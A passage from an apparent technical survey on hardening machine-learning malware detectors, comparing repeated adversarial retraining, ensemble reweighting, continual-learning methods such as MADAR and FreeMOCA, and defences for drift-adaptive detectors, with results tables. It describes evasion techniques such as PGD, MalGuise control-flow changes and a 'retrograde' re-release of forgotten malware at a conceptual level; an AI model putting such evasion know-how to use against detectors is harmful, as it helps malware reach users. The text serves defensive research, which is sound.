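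The Mokes figures are hard to reconcile. The one-shot model let through only 3 of 48 test files, yet the second round, against a model fitted to the same kind of data, produced 139 new examples from at most about 200 training files. Chance differences between two forests seem unlikely to explain the gap, which the paper doesn't discuss.

Jurečková and colleagues report no computing times, but fitting a forest to fewer than a thousand vectors takes seconds, so the attack must account for nearly all of a round's computing time. They also report queries, the number of times the tool runs the detector. On Mokes, a successful evasion took 16 queries on average against the original model and 932 against the one-shot model. At those rates, three successes against the one-shot model take more queries than all 130 successes in the first round, even without counting failed attempts. Later rounds can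 therefore require the most computation while producing the fewest examples.

The paper also says that repeated rounds increased the number of queries the attacker needed by up to two orders of magnitude. The largest increase was for Strab, where the average rose from 31 queries to 3,118, but only one file still evaded the final model, so the second figure comes from that file alone.

Repeated rounds also add more examples, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. The DCRat model trained on 155 adversarial examples in the one-shot version and on 465 in the repeated version. Making three altered versions of each file against the original detector, and then retraining once, would show how much of the gain comes from having more examples. I expect examples made against later models to be more useful than extra ones made against the original, but the experiment doesn't test this.

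### Fifteen rounds

In 2024, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used 15 rounds of attack and retraining to harden the antivirus component that reads reports of program behaviour. In each round, they added the new adversarial reports to those from earlier rounds, then trained the existing network for one more epoch on a mixture of original and adversarial reports. Before hardening, the attack succeeded on 74% to 80% of held-out malware, depending on how many changes it could make. Afterwards it succeeded on at most 1.6%, while accuracy on ordinary files went from 99.0% to 99.1%.

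The researchers also trained a version that identifies the malware family, and its accuracy on ordinary reports dropped during some rounds. They attribute this partly to catastrophic forgetting, and changing the ratio of ordinary to adversarial reports mostly fixed the problem. A full run took only about 45 hours, or three hours per round, because the attack edited the reports directly. Running every altered program to get a real report would have taken about seven years.

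McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, extended this procedure to seven Android detectors. Their attack learns by trial and error which pieces of code from harmless apps to add to a malicious one. During hardening, it has full access to the detector's scores. In each round, they train a new attacker from scratch, add every distinct evading version found along the way to the training set, and retrain the detector.

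For comparison, they ran the same number of rounds with a greedy attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks the pieces that lower the score most. They then tested both sets of detectors against both attacks, using malware from the two years after the training period.

| Attack used for hardening | Success of the greedy attack | Success of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35.6% | 62.4% |
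| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Training on REPLICANT's examples thus also protected detectors against the greedy attack, which they hadn't trained on, while training on the greedy attack's examples gave much less protection against REPLICANT. The difference was clearest for the ordinary linear detector. Both attacks still succeeded essentially every time after 15 rounds with the greedy attack, but only about 10% of the time after 15 rounds with REPLICANT. Repeated retraining gives little protection if every round explores the same narrow set of changes.

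McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of examples that an attacker produces while it is still learning. The greedy attack is deterministic and keeps making similar changes. It may also have produced fewer examples, which would explain part of the difference.

One poor result is not apparent from the averages. After a neural network called HCC was hardened with REPLICANT, the greedy attack still succeeded against it 51.2% of the time, slightly more than after hardening with the greedy attack itself (46.6%).

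Hardening also reduced ordinary accuracy. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 80.4% in the first month for the original detectors, 77.3% after hardening with the greedy attack and 74.8% after hardening with REPLICANT. The loss varied a lot between models. The bounded-weight detector of Demontis and colleagues fell from 78.7% to 60.8%, while a random forest fell only from 83.3% to 81.8% and was evaded by REPLICANT just 1.9% of the time.

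### Adjusting a vote among detectors

A defender can also respond to each attack without retraining any detector. *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented NashAE, which detects malware from its network traffic. It combines four models (logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network) and gives each a weight. The simulated attacker chooses how to mix several ways of altering traffic.

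The defender and the attacker take turns, with the defender looking for weights that minimize the attack's success and the attacker looking for a mixture that maximizes it. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. No formula gives this equilibrium, so NashAE uses Bayesian optimization, which tries some weights, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses that model to decide which weights to try next.

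The paper calls this adversarial training, but its algorithm changes only the weights and does not refit the four models. On one dataset, an attacker who adapted the mixture cut the detection rate of a rival method, Omni, from over 80% to 22%, while NashAE stayed at about 80%. On another dataset, NashAE kept a detection rate of over 75%. It settled after about 15 iterations.

Adjusting four weights takes much less computation than refitting four models, but no ordinary weighted vote will catch a file that all four models miss. Zhuang and colleagues also altered traffic features under a set of validity rules instead of producing real traffic, which they name as a limitation.

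### More rounds or a fresh start

The studies differ in what they carry over from one round to the next.

| Study | Rounds | Model at each update | Earlier adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tan | 10 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | 15 | Continued for one epoch | Kept |
| Jurečková and colleagues | 3 to 5 | Fitted again on all the data | Kept |
| McFadden and colleagues | 15 | Retrained, starting point not stated | Kept |
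| Zhuang and colleagues | About 15 | Same four models, new weights | Not stated |

None of these five studies varies only whether training starts from scratch or from the existing model. The comparison between one-shot and repeated training for the three Windows families is evidence for more rounds, though the reservation about the number of examples still applies. Both arms of that comparison refit the forest, so it cannot show whether refitting was necessary.

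The 2024 experiment suggests that full retraining isn't always necessary, since by the end almost no attacks succeeded against a network that the researchers had only continued to train. But that network might have done equally well, or reached the same point in fewer rounds, if they had retrained it from scratch each time. Comparing its result with the random forests' result can't show which method is better, because the detectors, features and attacks are all different.

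Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also kept using the old data, so their updates weren't incremental. A defender who trains only on the newest batch may go back and forth like the one who alternates between models A and B, but the studies that clearly describe their training data don't test this.

A direct test would train two copies of one detector on the same data. At each update, one copy would retrain from scratch and the other would continue from its previous weights, with the same accumulated examples available to both. But the attacker would soon be responding to two different models, so the two collections of examples would diverge. Researchers could run one version of the test with a shared collection, to isolate the effect of the starting weights, and another with separate collections, to compare the overall results of the two methods. Both versions would need to end with new attacks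 of equal length on both models.

### When the attacker finds nothing new

Jurečková and colleagues' contest ended when one attack tool, with one set of changes and a limited search, stopped finding new adversarial examples in the training files. They describe this as an approximate Nash equilibrium, at which the defender has exhausted the attacker's options, but that claim is broader than what they observed. Even a sharp decline in new examples doesn't reliably show that the end is near. For Strab, the number fell to 25 in the third round and rose to 99 in the fourth.

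The number of new adversarial examples found in each round depends heavily on the attacker's training budget. McFadden and colleagues compared a constant budget per round with one that doubled every five rounds. With the constant budget, the number of new examples fell from 15,776 in the first round to 134 in the tenth and 88 in the eleventh. With the growing budget, the number rose from 541 in the tenth round to 3,444 in the eleventh, right after the budget doubled. A defender who tested only against the constant budget could easily have concluded that retraining was almost finished.

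Searching harder takes a lot of computation, though. Under the growing schedule, the last five rounds used about 57% of the attacker's training updates but found about 13% of the examples. This comparison doesn't measure how much the late examples improved the detectors.

A larger budget can't reveal weaknesses to changes the simulated attacker can't make. McFadden and colleagues measured this by hardening detectors using only half of the available code pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half and 91.3% of the time with access to all the pieces. The held-out pieces were also code copied from harmless apps, so a real attacker could undo most of the protection without a fundamentally new technique.

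The result also depends on which attacker is used in the final test. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that new files from the last round's attacker resemble the ones the detector has just trained on, so they train a new attacker from scratch before reporting a result. Their formal guarantee is that if the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, the detector resists with probability *p*. This is close to a definition, and researchers can only estimate *p* from the best attacker they manage to train, so a stronger one would lower the estimate.

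Small test sets add statistical uncertainty. If none of 50 files evades the detector, the true evasion rate for similar files under the same attack could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

Simulations also favor the defender, who receives every successful adversarial example with the correct label at the end of each round. In practice, files that evade the detector may go unnoticed for months, and the defender may only ever find a few of them. On the other hand, the simulated attackers in the hardening experiments can see the detector's scores, which most real attackers can't.

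Before ending the rounds, a defender can double the attack budget, train a new attacker, and try alterations that were left out of training. If any of these produces many new adversarial examples, the earlier rounds stopped finding them because the simulated attacker was too limited.

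## Incremental learning on changing malware

Most research on incremental updates measures how much a detector forgets when it learns mainly from new files, as malware and harmless software change over the months. It does not include an attacker. In 2022, Rahman, Coull and Wright tested methods from image recognition for reducing this forgetting and found that they worked poorly on malware. Replay, which mixes stored old files into each new batch, worked best.

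In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results largely to the variety of malware. They counted 2,899 labelled families in EMBER's malicious files from 2018. Of the 913 families present in January, only 551 appeared again in February, along with 425 that had not been present in January. The larger families also split into several groups that lie far apart in feature space, sometimes closer to another family than to each other. A small sample of old files can easily miss some of these groups.

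### New files and new families

Continual learning covers two problems that differ greatly in difficulty. In domain-incremental learning, the files change, but the classifier still labels each one malicious or harmless. In class-incremental learning, the classifier identifies the malware family, and each update adds new families.

Rahman and colleagues trained a neural network on EMBER one month at a time, without any protection against forgetting. It averaged 93.1% accuracy at classifying files as malicious or harmless, compared with 96.4% for a network trained at every step on all the data so far. When they instead added new malware families in batches, the unprotected network averaged 26.5% and the network trained on all the data averaged 86.5%.

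The gap is much larger for family classification because the new batch contains no examples of the old families. Training on it therefore raises the scores of the five new families and lowers those of all the others. For malware detection, each month's data includes both malicious and harmless examples, and much of what separates them in June also separated them in January.

Updating a detector on adversarial examples is easier than teaching a classifier new malware families, because the label "malicious" already exists. The large figures for forgetting come mostly from family classification and overstate the danger for a detector. Still, a fall in accuracy from 96.4% to 93.1% nearly doubles the errors. Accuracy also combines missed malware with false alarms, so these results can't show how recall changes at a fixed false positive rate.

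### How the methods protect old knowledge

Replay adds the stored files to the training loss. Sun, Daoudi and colleagues, in *Temporal-Incremental Learning for Android Malware Detection*, use a version that also compares the new model's outputs with the old model's:

*L* = *C*(new files) + *C*(stored files) + *λ* × sum over earlier updates *t* of KL(*qₜ*, *pₜ*)

*C* is the cross-entropy, which for a single file is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The last term is computed on the new files. For the families first learned at update *t*, *pₜ* contains the old model's probabilities and *qₜ* contains the new model's. The KL divergence, the sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*) over those families, is zero if the two models agree and grows as they diverge. *λ* sets the weight given to this agreement.

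The second approach stores no files and penalises changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method of this kind, uses the loss

*L* = *C*(new files) + (*λ*/2) × sum over weights *i* of *Fᵢ* (*θᵢ* − *θᵢ*(old))²

where *Fᵢ* estimates how strongly the old model's outputs on the old data depended on weight *i*. Suppose that a weight was 0, that the new files alone would move it to 1, and that their loss is ½(*θ* − 1)². With *λ* = 1, the best compromise is 1/(1 + *F*). A weight with *F* = 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with *F* = 0.1 moves to 0.91. The update therefore uses the weights that mattered least before.

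EWC has done little for malware detectors so far. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured 84.85% recall with EWC and 84.89% with plain fine-tuning on one set of apps. They set *λ* to 0.001, which may have been too small for the penalty to have any effect. In *FreeMOCA*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026) found EWC slightly worse than no protection on EMBER, at 90.9% accuracy compared with 92.1%.

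A third approach gives each task its own parameters, which later training doesn't change. Choosing the right parameters requires knowing which task a file belongs to, and this isn't known for a new program, so Ghiani and colleagues exclude these methods. An add-on detector like EXE-scanner also has its own parameters, but it doesn't need to identify the task because it checks every file that the first detector has labeled benign.

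### Which old files to replay

MADAR is a method for choosing the replayed files. At each update, it works as follows:

1. Take all the new files and set a budget for old ones.
2. Divide the budget between malicious and harmless files, equally for EMBER and in a ratio of one to nine for Android apps. Pick the harmless files at random.
3. Divide the malicious share among the families, either in proportion to their size or equally.
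4. Within each family, use an isolation forest to find unusual files. This method splits the data at random many times and looks for files that only a few splits separate from the rest. Half of the family's share goes to unusual files and half to typical ones.
5. Train the model on the new and replayed files together.

The table gives average accuracy on EMBER. The results use the proportional division for classifying files as malicious or harmless and the equal division for classifying them by family. The random method picks old files without regard to family.

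| Decision | Old files replayed | Random choice | MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless | 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| | 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| | 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| | 200,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Family | 100 | 51.9% | 66.4% |
| | 1,000 | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| | 20,000 | 84.6% | 85.8% |

For a detector, the number of old files replayed matters far more than which files they are. Fine-tuning loses 3.3 points. Replaying 1,000 old files recovers about half a point of that loss, and replaying 200,000 recovers nearly three points, regardless of how the defender selects them. Careful selection helps when a classifier has to retain a hundred families from a hundred files.

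The Android results are similar. With 50,000 replayed apps, MADAR and random choice both reached 96.9%. Full retraining on about 680,000 apps reached 97.3%, and fine-tuning reached 94.4%. About nine in ten of these apps were harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 90%.

MADAR's lead over older methods is much larger but harder to trust. The score for one of them, experience replay, fell from 80.6% with 1,000 stored files to 70.0% with 200,000, although random replay improved over the same range. Storing more old files shouldn't make a detector forget more, so the settings may have been poor. Experience replay also did 20 points worse than no protection against forgetting, which makes it easy to beat.

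MADAR also saves less than its budget suggests, because the defender trains on fewer files but still has to store all of them. It picks the files to replay from a pool of every file collected so far. The experiments don't measure how well it works if the defender deletes most old files after each update and can only choose from the rest.

### Ten years of Android malware

Tests on new families usually show each family only once. Sun and colleagues point out that real families last for years and change during that time. When they trained a classifier on eight Android families from before 2012, its accuracy on later members of the same families fell steadily. An update therefore has to learn new families, follow changes in known ones and remember old versions that may still be around.

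The test used 1.2 million malicious apps from 696 families, collected over ten years. Training had 16 steps, at least four months apart, and each step began only after at least four families had 20 or more new samples each. For replay, the classifier kept a total of 10,000 old apps, chosen at random and divided equally among the families, so 500 families would get 20 apps each.

The researchers represented the apps both as images made from their code and as numbers describing which functions call which. The table gives the average accuracy on families the classifier had trained on, the total computing time for all 16 steps, and the largest amount of data stored at once. The replay method in the table uses the loss given above.

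| Representation | Update | Accuracy | Time | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | New apps only | 51.6% | 189 h | 10.8 GB |
| | Replay | 56.3% | 207 h | 13.0 GB |
| | Full retraining | 63.2% | 1,080 h | 58.3 GB |
| Function calls | New apps only | 64.7% | 80 h | 7.3 GB |
| | Replay | 69.7% | 142 h | 8.1 GB |
| | Full retraining | 75.1% | 441 h | 36.2 GB |

On images, replay saved 81% of the time and 78% of the storage compared with full retraining, but lost seven points of accuracy. It closed less than half of the gap between training on only new apps and training on everything. The averages overstate replay's performance because the 10,000 stored apps included nearly all the old data in the first few steps. The gap to full retraining grew in later steps, when the stored apps covered less of the old data.

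Full retraining took 1,080 hours over 16 steps, an average of 67.5 hours per step on a single graphics processor. Sun and colleagues call it impractical because it can take more than a month, but the steps are at least four months apart, so the processor would be busy only about 2% of the time. Although the last steps took longer than average, a defender who updates only every few months gains little from the faster method, while one who updates every day could not finish a 67-hour run in time.

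Sun and colleagues also built a classifier that uses both representations. With replay, it reached 70.5% in 202 hours. They didn't retrain this classifier on all the data, so we don't know how much it loses from incremental training. Comparing it with full retraining on function calls alone makes the loss look smaller than it probably is.

All of these apps were malicious, so the experiment could not produce false alarms. It measures how well a classifier sorts malware that something else has already detected.

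### Averaging the old and new weights

FreeMOCA stores no old files. It trains the existing network on the new files and then moves the result part of the way back towards the old network:

*θ*(final) = (1 − *λ*) × *θ*(old) + *λ* × *θ*(trained)

In the adaptive version, each layer gets its own *λ*. Layers that changed more get smaller values, which keep them closer to their old weights.

Averaging two networks usually produces a useless one because their parts don't correspond, but here one network was trained starting from the other, so their filters still match. If the loss curves only moderately between the two, the loss of the average is at most the weighted average of their losses plus a term that grows with the square of the distance between them. Asadi and colleagues apply this to the loss on the new files. The same reasoning holds for the old files, but the guarantee is limited there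 because, if the trained network has forgotten a lot, the bound allows the average to have a share *λ* of the added loss.

The experiments used the same EMBER data as MADAR's. The table gives average accuracy.

| Decision | New files only | FreeMOCA | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless, EMBER | 92.1% | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| Malicious or harmless, Android | 96.0% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
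| Family, EMBER | 22.9% | 66.3% | 88.5% |
| Family, Android | 26.5% | 66.1% | 86.1% |

On the EMBER detection task, the best of six variants scored 93.6% and the worst scored 92.2%, practically the same as fine-tuning. A defender who picked a variant beforehand could expect an improvement over fine-tuning of perhaps one percentage point. On EMBER families, the strongest competing method scored 64.1%. FreeMOCA's result ranged from about 64% to 69% across five random seeds, so its two-point lead is uncertain.

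Asadi and colleagues also report almost no forgetting. On EMBER families, accuracy on earlier batches fell by an average of 0.6 points after later updates. This measure compares a family's current accuracy with its accuracy just after training, so the drop will be small if the classifier never learned the family well. The network still scored 22 points below full retraining, and most of that shortfall probably comes from pulling the weights back before the network had properly learned the new families.

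Storing no old files lowers accuracy compared with storing a few. MADAR reached 66.4% on the same families by replaying 100 old files and 79.4% by replaying 1,000, although it used a different network and picked its thousand from the full collection, which may be part of its advantage. A thousand EMBER vectors take up about 9.5 MB, less than the 16 MB that FreeMOCA needs for its copy of the old network. FreeMOCA therefore makes most sense where privacy rules or contracts forbid keeping any old files. It also trained quickly, taking 49 seconds per pass over the data compared with 679 for the strongest competitor on EMBER families, but Asadi and colleagues don't give a time for full retraining.

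### Penalising new mistakes

Flips like those Kozak and colleagues found after adversarial training also occur without any attack. Forgetting from one update to the next is the share of files that went from correctly to incorrectly classified minus the share that went the other way. Because the two can cancel out, Ghiani and colleagues counted the newly misclassified files separately.

In one study, researchers updated Android detectors every three months and tested each one on all the periods up to then. After fine-tuning on new apps alone, the classification of about 3% of the malicious apps flipped at each update. With a linear detector and one of the weight-penalty methods, the share reached 6.4%.

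To reduce flips, Ghiani and colleagues added a penalty from image recognition called positive congruent training. For each training file *x*, it adds

*λ* × [*α* + *β* × (1 if the old model got *x* right, otherwise 0)] × ½ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(old)(*x*)‖²

to the ordinary loss. The last factor is half the squared distance between the outputs of the new and old models. With the chosen values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, a file that the old model classified correctly has a weight of 1.5, and one that it got wrong still has a weight of 1.

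The second weight helps to explain this drawback. Suppose that the ordinary loss were also half a squared distance, between the new output and the correct one, and that *λ* = 1. For a file the old model missed, the total loss would then be lowest halfway between the old wrong output and the correct one. The penalty that helps preserve the old model's correct outputs therefore also limits how far training corrects its errors.

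The table gives results on the TESSERACT dataset, with apps from 2014 to 2018. Flips and past recall cover the periods up to each update. Future recall covers the latest period and all those after it.

| Update | Malware flips | Goodware flips | Past recall | Future recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 2.92% | 0.27% | 84.9% | 70.8% |
| New apps with penalty | 1.75% | 0.08% | 81.3% | 61.9% |
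| All apps so far | 0.54% | 0.07% | 92.3% | 71.1% |

The penalty prevented about 40% of the malware flips, but the detector missed more malware overall, especially in later periods. The prevented flips amounted to 1.2% of past malicious apps, while recall on those apps fell by 3.6 points. A defender would accept this only if they considered missing a threat the detector used to catch much worse than an ordinary miss.

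On another dataset, ELSA, the penalty reduced malware flips from 3.2% to 1.1% and raised precision from 86% to 90%, while recall fell only from 84.0% to 83.7%. But recall fell by 12 points for a larger network that takes the apps' instructions as input.

Precision rose in all of these cases, so the penalty made the detectors flag fewer samples. A lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. Ghiani and colleagues didn't compare the detectors at the same false positive rate, and doing so could make the loss look smaller.

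The last row of the table is the most relevant to the choice between full retraining and incremental learning. For that row, the researchers continued training the existing network on all the old and new apps instead of starting again. This reduced malware flips by about four-fifths and raised past recall by seven points. Most of the benefit evidently came from the old data, and getting it didn't require discarding the old weights. Future recall barely improved, though, which suggests that old apps help mainly with old malware.

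### When to update

Incremental and full updates can be combined. FARM (2026) first adapts from a few samples, then retrains fully once it has collected 100. The initial adaptation gives some protection while the defender has too few files to justify refitting the model, and full retraining stops small corrections from accumulating indefinitely. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but the right number depends on the detector and on how varied the samples are, because a hundred nearly identical files contain much less information than a hundred from different families.

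Defenders can also update the detector either on a fixed schedule or when a trigger occurs. A monthly schedule is predictable, but it may waste an update in a month with little change or leave the detector outdated for weeks after a sudden one. With drift-triggered retraining, the defender monitors incoming files or the model's outputs and updates the model when they differ enough from the training data. Ghiani and colleagues regard such monitoring as a complement to their method, because monitoring determines when to update and their method limits the damage.

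A fair comparison of triggered and scheduled updates has to count the updates and the labelling work as well as measure accuracy. A trigger that fires every week may give better detection than a monthly schedule simply because it updates the detector four times as often. The trigger also needs a threshold, and changes in harmless software can set it off. Analysts may then have to label a large batch of files that the detector was still handling correctly.

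Drift triggers are less suited to detecting evasion, because they respond to files that look unusual or that the model classifies with low confidence, while an attacker tries to make a malicious file look ordinary and harmless. A few dozen such files among millions would hardly change any overall statistic. A defender who relies on drift monitoring therefore needs another way to find files that evade the detector, such as analysts' reports or dynamic analysis.

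### From drift to evasion

Attackers can exploit forgetting through what Rahman and colleagues call the retrograde malware attack. The attacker waits until incremental updates have made the detector forget an old malicious program, then releases that program again with few or no changes. Replay and full retraining protect against this directly. The flip rates measured by Ghiani and colleagues give a rough idea of the opportunity for this attack, although the attacker would still have to find out which programs the detector had forgotten, and signatures would stop exact copies.

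In other forms of evasion, unlike drift, the attacker responds to the update. The malware of 2018 did not depend on which method researchers used to train on it, so a method that does well on those files has only kept up with a fixed sequence. Few experiments combine drift with attacks on the updated detector.

Continual Adversarial Defense, a method from image recognition, comes closer to updating against adversarial examples. It learns successive attacks incrementally, much as the detectors in the malware studies learn each new month of samples, which suits a defender who discovers one evasion technique at a time. But examples of a new attack are harder to obtain for malware, because the altered programs must still work. Learning known attacks also doesn't guarantee resistance to adaptive ones.

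Of the methods in this section, replay probably transfers best to adversarial examples. Several of the experiments with repeated rounds already kept earlier adversarial examples, and a defender who can't train on all of them could choose a sample as MADAR does. The defender could divide the sample budget by attack technique instead of by malware family. An equal division would keep rare techniques in the sample, while a proportional one might leave almost no examples of a technique that the defender had caught only a few times.

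Methods that keep the new model close to the old one are riskier, because the attacker has just evaded the old model. For a linear detector, averaging the weights also averages the scores. If the old detector gives an evading file a score of −0.4 and training raises it to 1.0, averaging with a weight of *λ* = 0.6 on the new model gives 0.44, and the detector still catches the file. If the old score was −3.4, the average is −0.76 and the file gets through again, so averaging undoes the correction for the files that fooled the old detector most.

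The flip penalty has a similar weakness but is easier to fix. Setting *α* to zero would remove the penalty from files that the old model got wrong, including the adversarial examples, and keep it on those it got right. In the tests on ordinary apps, lower values of *α* gave better overall detection but more flips. These tests included no adversarial examples, so it is not known how this balance would change under attack.

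### Corrupted updates

Incremental updates also let an attacker influence the detector through its training data. If malicious files labeled "harmless" enter a batch, the detector learns to pass similar files. Ghiani and colleagues assume that all labels are correct, and the comparisons with full retraining above don't test deliberate corruption either.

Bad files can also harm full retraining, but a few of them usually have less influence among millions of files than in a batch of a few hundred. The passive-aggressive correction without a cap is the extreme case because each update uses a single file.

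Methods that prevent forgetting can prolong the damage from mislabelled files. If such a file enters the replay sample, the model trains on it again in later updates, and a penalty on changing important weights may protect what the model learned from it. Waiting for antivirus verdicts to settle, as Joyce and colleagues did for at least 90 days, catches some wrong labels but delays the response to new malware. A defender who can't wait can instead test each update on a trusted set of files that is never used for training, and reject the update if known malware starts to get through. This test won't reveal corruption that affects only files unlike those in the trusted set.

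Recovery from a bad update depends on what the defender has kept. Restoring a saved copy of the model removes the bad update, but also every good one made since. In a boosted-tree detector, the defender can delete the trees trained on one bad batch, but later trees were fitted to the errors those trees left and may not work properly without them. If the defender has kept the old files, they can correct the labels and retrain from the last model known to be sound, or from scratch if nobody knows when the corruption began.

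## Hardening a detector that is updated every month

Li, Akil and Bertino, in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested drift and evasion together. They took AdvDA, a detector that adapts each month to new malware, and hardened it in eight ways, using malware from 2024. The hardened versions resisted the kind of attack they had trained on better, but not the other kind. Altering old files as well as new ones helped greatly against one attack, but against the other it helped little and cut the detector's recall by more than half.

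### How the detector adapts

Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, designed AdvDA for defenders who can label only a few new files at each update. A network trained mostly on old malware may learn shortcuts. For instance, if much of that malware is packed (compressed or encrypted), the network may learn to treat signs of packing as signs of malware. It will then miss new malware that lacks these signs and flag harmless programs that have them.

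AdvDA tries to learn only features that work for both old and new files. The name is short for adversarial domain adaptation, where "adversarial" refers to parts of the model with opposite goals and has nothing to do with an attacker. The parts are:

- The feature extractor, *g*, turns a file into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the hardening study.
- The classifier, *f*, uses these numbers to decide whether the file is malicious.
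- The discriminator, *d*, uses the same numbers to guess whether the file is old or new.

Let *S* be the old labelled files and *T* the new ones. Training solves

min over *g* and *f* of [ *L*(*S*) + *λ₁* *L*(*T*) + *λ₂* *Ω*(*S*, *T*) ]

*L* is the classification loss, and *Ω* measures how well the best discriminator can tell old files from new ones:

*Ω*(*S*, *T*) = max over *d* of [ −(loss of *d* on *S*) − (loss of *d* on *T*) ]

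If the discriminator is always right and certain, both of its losses are 0 and so is *Ω*. If it can only guess, each loss is log 2, or 0.69, and *Ω* is about −1.39. Lowering *Ω* therefore pushes the feature extractor to produce numbers from which the discriminator can't tell a file's age, while the other two terms keep those numbers useful for detecting malware.

In the hardening study, *λ₁* was 0.5 and *λ₂* was 0.02. At that value of *λ₂*, *Ω* can change the objective by at most 0.028, so aligning old and new files may contribute little. Li, Akil and Bertino didn't test a version without this alignment.

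AdvDA trains a new model on old and new files together. Li, Iyengar and colleagues report that it beats both cold-start and warm-start training, but this is weaker evidence against full retraining than it sounds. Their cold-start models trained only on the few new files. Their warm-start model for images was close to full retraining, since it started with weights learned from ordinary photographs and then trained on both old and new files. AdvDA was 2.4 points more accurate than this model with 20 new labelled files, but only half a point more accurate with 300. In *LFreeDA*, where a model labels the new files, Li and Bertino (2025) also found no clear advantage for AdvDA over warm-start training on images.

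### Continuing from the adapted model

Hardening starts from an ordinary AdvDA model. The feature extractor and classifier keep their weights, the discriminator starts afresh, and training continues with altered inputs *S̃* and *T̃*:

min over *g* and *f* of [ *L*(*S̃*) + *λ₁* *L*(*T̃*) + *λ₂* *Ω*(*S̃*, *T̃*) ]

All eight hardened versions alter the new files. They differ in the attack they use to do this and in how they treat the old files, which some versions leave unchanged.

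The objective comes from image recognition. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, proved that a model's error rate on new data under attack is, apart from a statistical error term, at most

3 × (error on old data) + worst case over alterations of [ (difference between old and altered new data) + 2 × (error on altered new data) ]

The bound includes the old data unaltered, so it gives no reason to alter them. In tests on four image collections, altering the old data also made little difference, changing average accuracy under attack by between −0.8 and +1.9 points.

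The hardening step reuses weights but also trains on the old files again at every update, so it is fine-tuning rather than incremental training. The hardening apparently doesn't carry over from one month to the next, since the procedure starts each time from an undefended model. The monthly update isn't quite full retraining either, because the defender uses each month's new files only once. The December model learns from files from March to May and from November, but not from those labelled between July and October. Keeping those files would take little storage.

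### Five months and two attacks

The old data consist of malware from March to May 2024 and harmless files from clean Windows installations and common applications. The first update adds 500 labelled malicious and harmless files from July, and the test uses malware from August. Four more updates follow the same pattern, and the last trains on files from November and tests on malware from December. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

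The 500 files include two or three harmless files for every malicious one, so only about 115 to 170 are malicious. Each month's malware came from 92 to 126 families, so the detector received only one or two new malicious files per family on average. This may help explain why the undefended detector's recall was only 70.3%, averaged over false positive rates (FPRs) of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. With fewer than 500 labels, its threshold rose so close to 1 that the detector became unusable at low FPRs.

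Li, Akil and Bertino picked the 500 files at random. A defender might instead use a drift detector to choose which files to label, but this adds another component that attackers can target. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

The malware detector reads each program as a greyscale image, in which each byte becomes a pixel with a brightness between 0 and 255. The image is then shrunk considerably. Li and Bertino, who used the same malware, shrank theirs to 56 × 56 pixels, so each pixel represents about 320 bytes of a 1 MB program.

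The two attacks work at different levels:

- PGD, the gradient method that Dyrmishi and colleagues used, has full access to the model and can change every pixel, by up to 2 brightness levels in one version and up to 8 in the other. It takes 20 steps, compared with 5 when making training examples. Like other feature-space attacks, it produces no working program.
- MalGuise changes the program itself. It alters the control flow, the order in which parts of the code run, in ways meant to preserve the program's function, and adds at most 5% to its size. It sees only the detector's score and searches for changes that lower it.

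Both attacks ran afresh against each hardened model, so these are adaptive attacks.

### Small changes to every pixel

PGD evaded the undefended detector every time. The table shows its average success rate over the five months and three FPRs after the detector was trained on changes of up to 2 levels.

| Files altered in training | Success with changes up to 2 levels | Success with changes up to 8 levels | Recall without an attack |
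|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 70.3% |
| New only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 68.4% |
| New and old, to cause errors | 3.2% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
| New and old, to shift the output | 3.7% | 86.7% | 69.0% |

In the third row, training alters the old files to push the detector towards the wrong verdict. In the last row, it alters them to move the detector's output as far as possible from its output on the original files, regardless of which verdict is correct.

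Altering the old files to cause errors, rather than only the new ones, cut the small attack's success to about a ninth. It lowered recall by less than two points and added about 11 minutes of computing per month. The benefit was much larger than Wang and colleagues found on images.

Li, Akil and Bertino explain that PGD makes much the same changes from file to file, so resistance learned on old files carries over to new ones. The number of files may also matter, because altering the old training set of about 9,000 files gives the detector 18 times as many different files to learn from as altering the 500 new ones. In the image experiments, most of the new data was available for training, though without labels. Altering only 500 of the old malware and harmless files would help separate the two explanations. If the attack's success rate then stayed near 28.6%, most of the benefit would come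 from having more files.

None of these versions resisted changes of up to 8 levels well. Training on changes of that size lowered the larger attack's success rate to 12.1% when it altered both old and new files, but recall fell to 57.5%. The defender therefore has to guess how large the changes will be, although real attackers have no reason to keep to such a limit.

### Changes to the program itself

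Versions hardened against MalGuise trained on altered malware and unaltered harmless files. The hours in the table are per monthly update.

| Malware altered in training | MalGuise success | Recall without an attack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| New only | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| New and old | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

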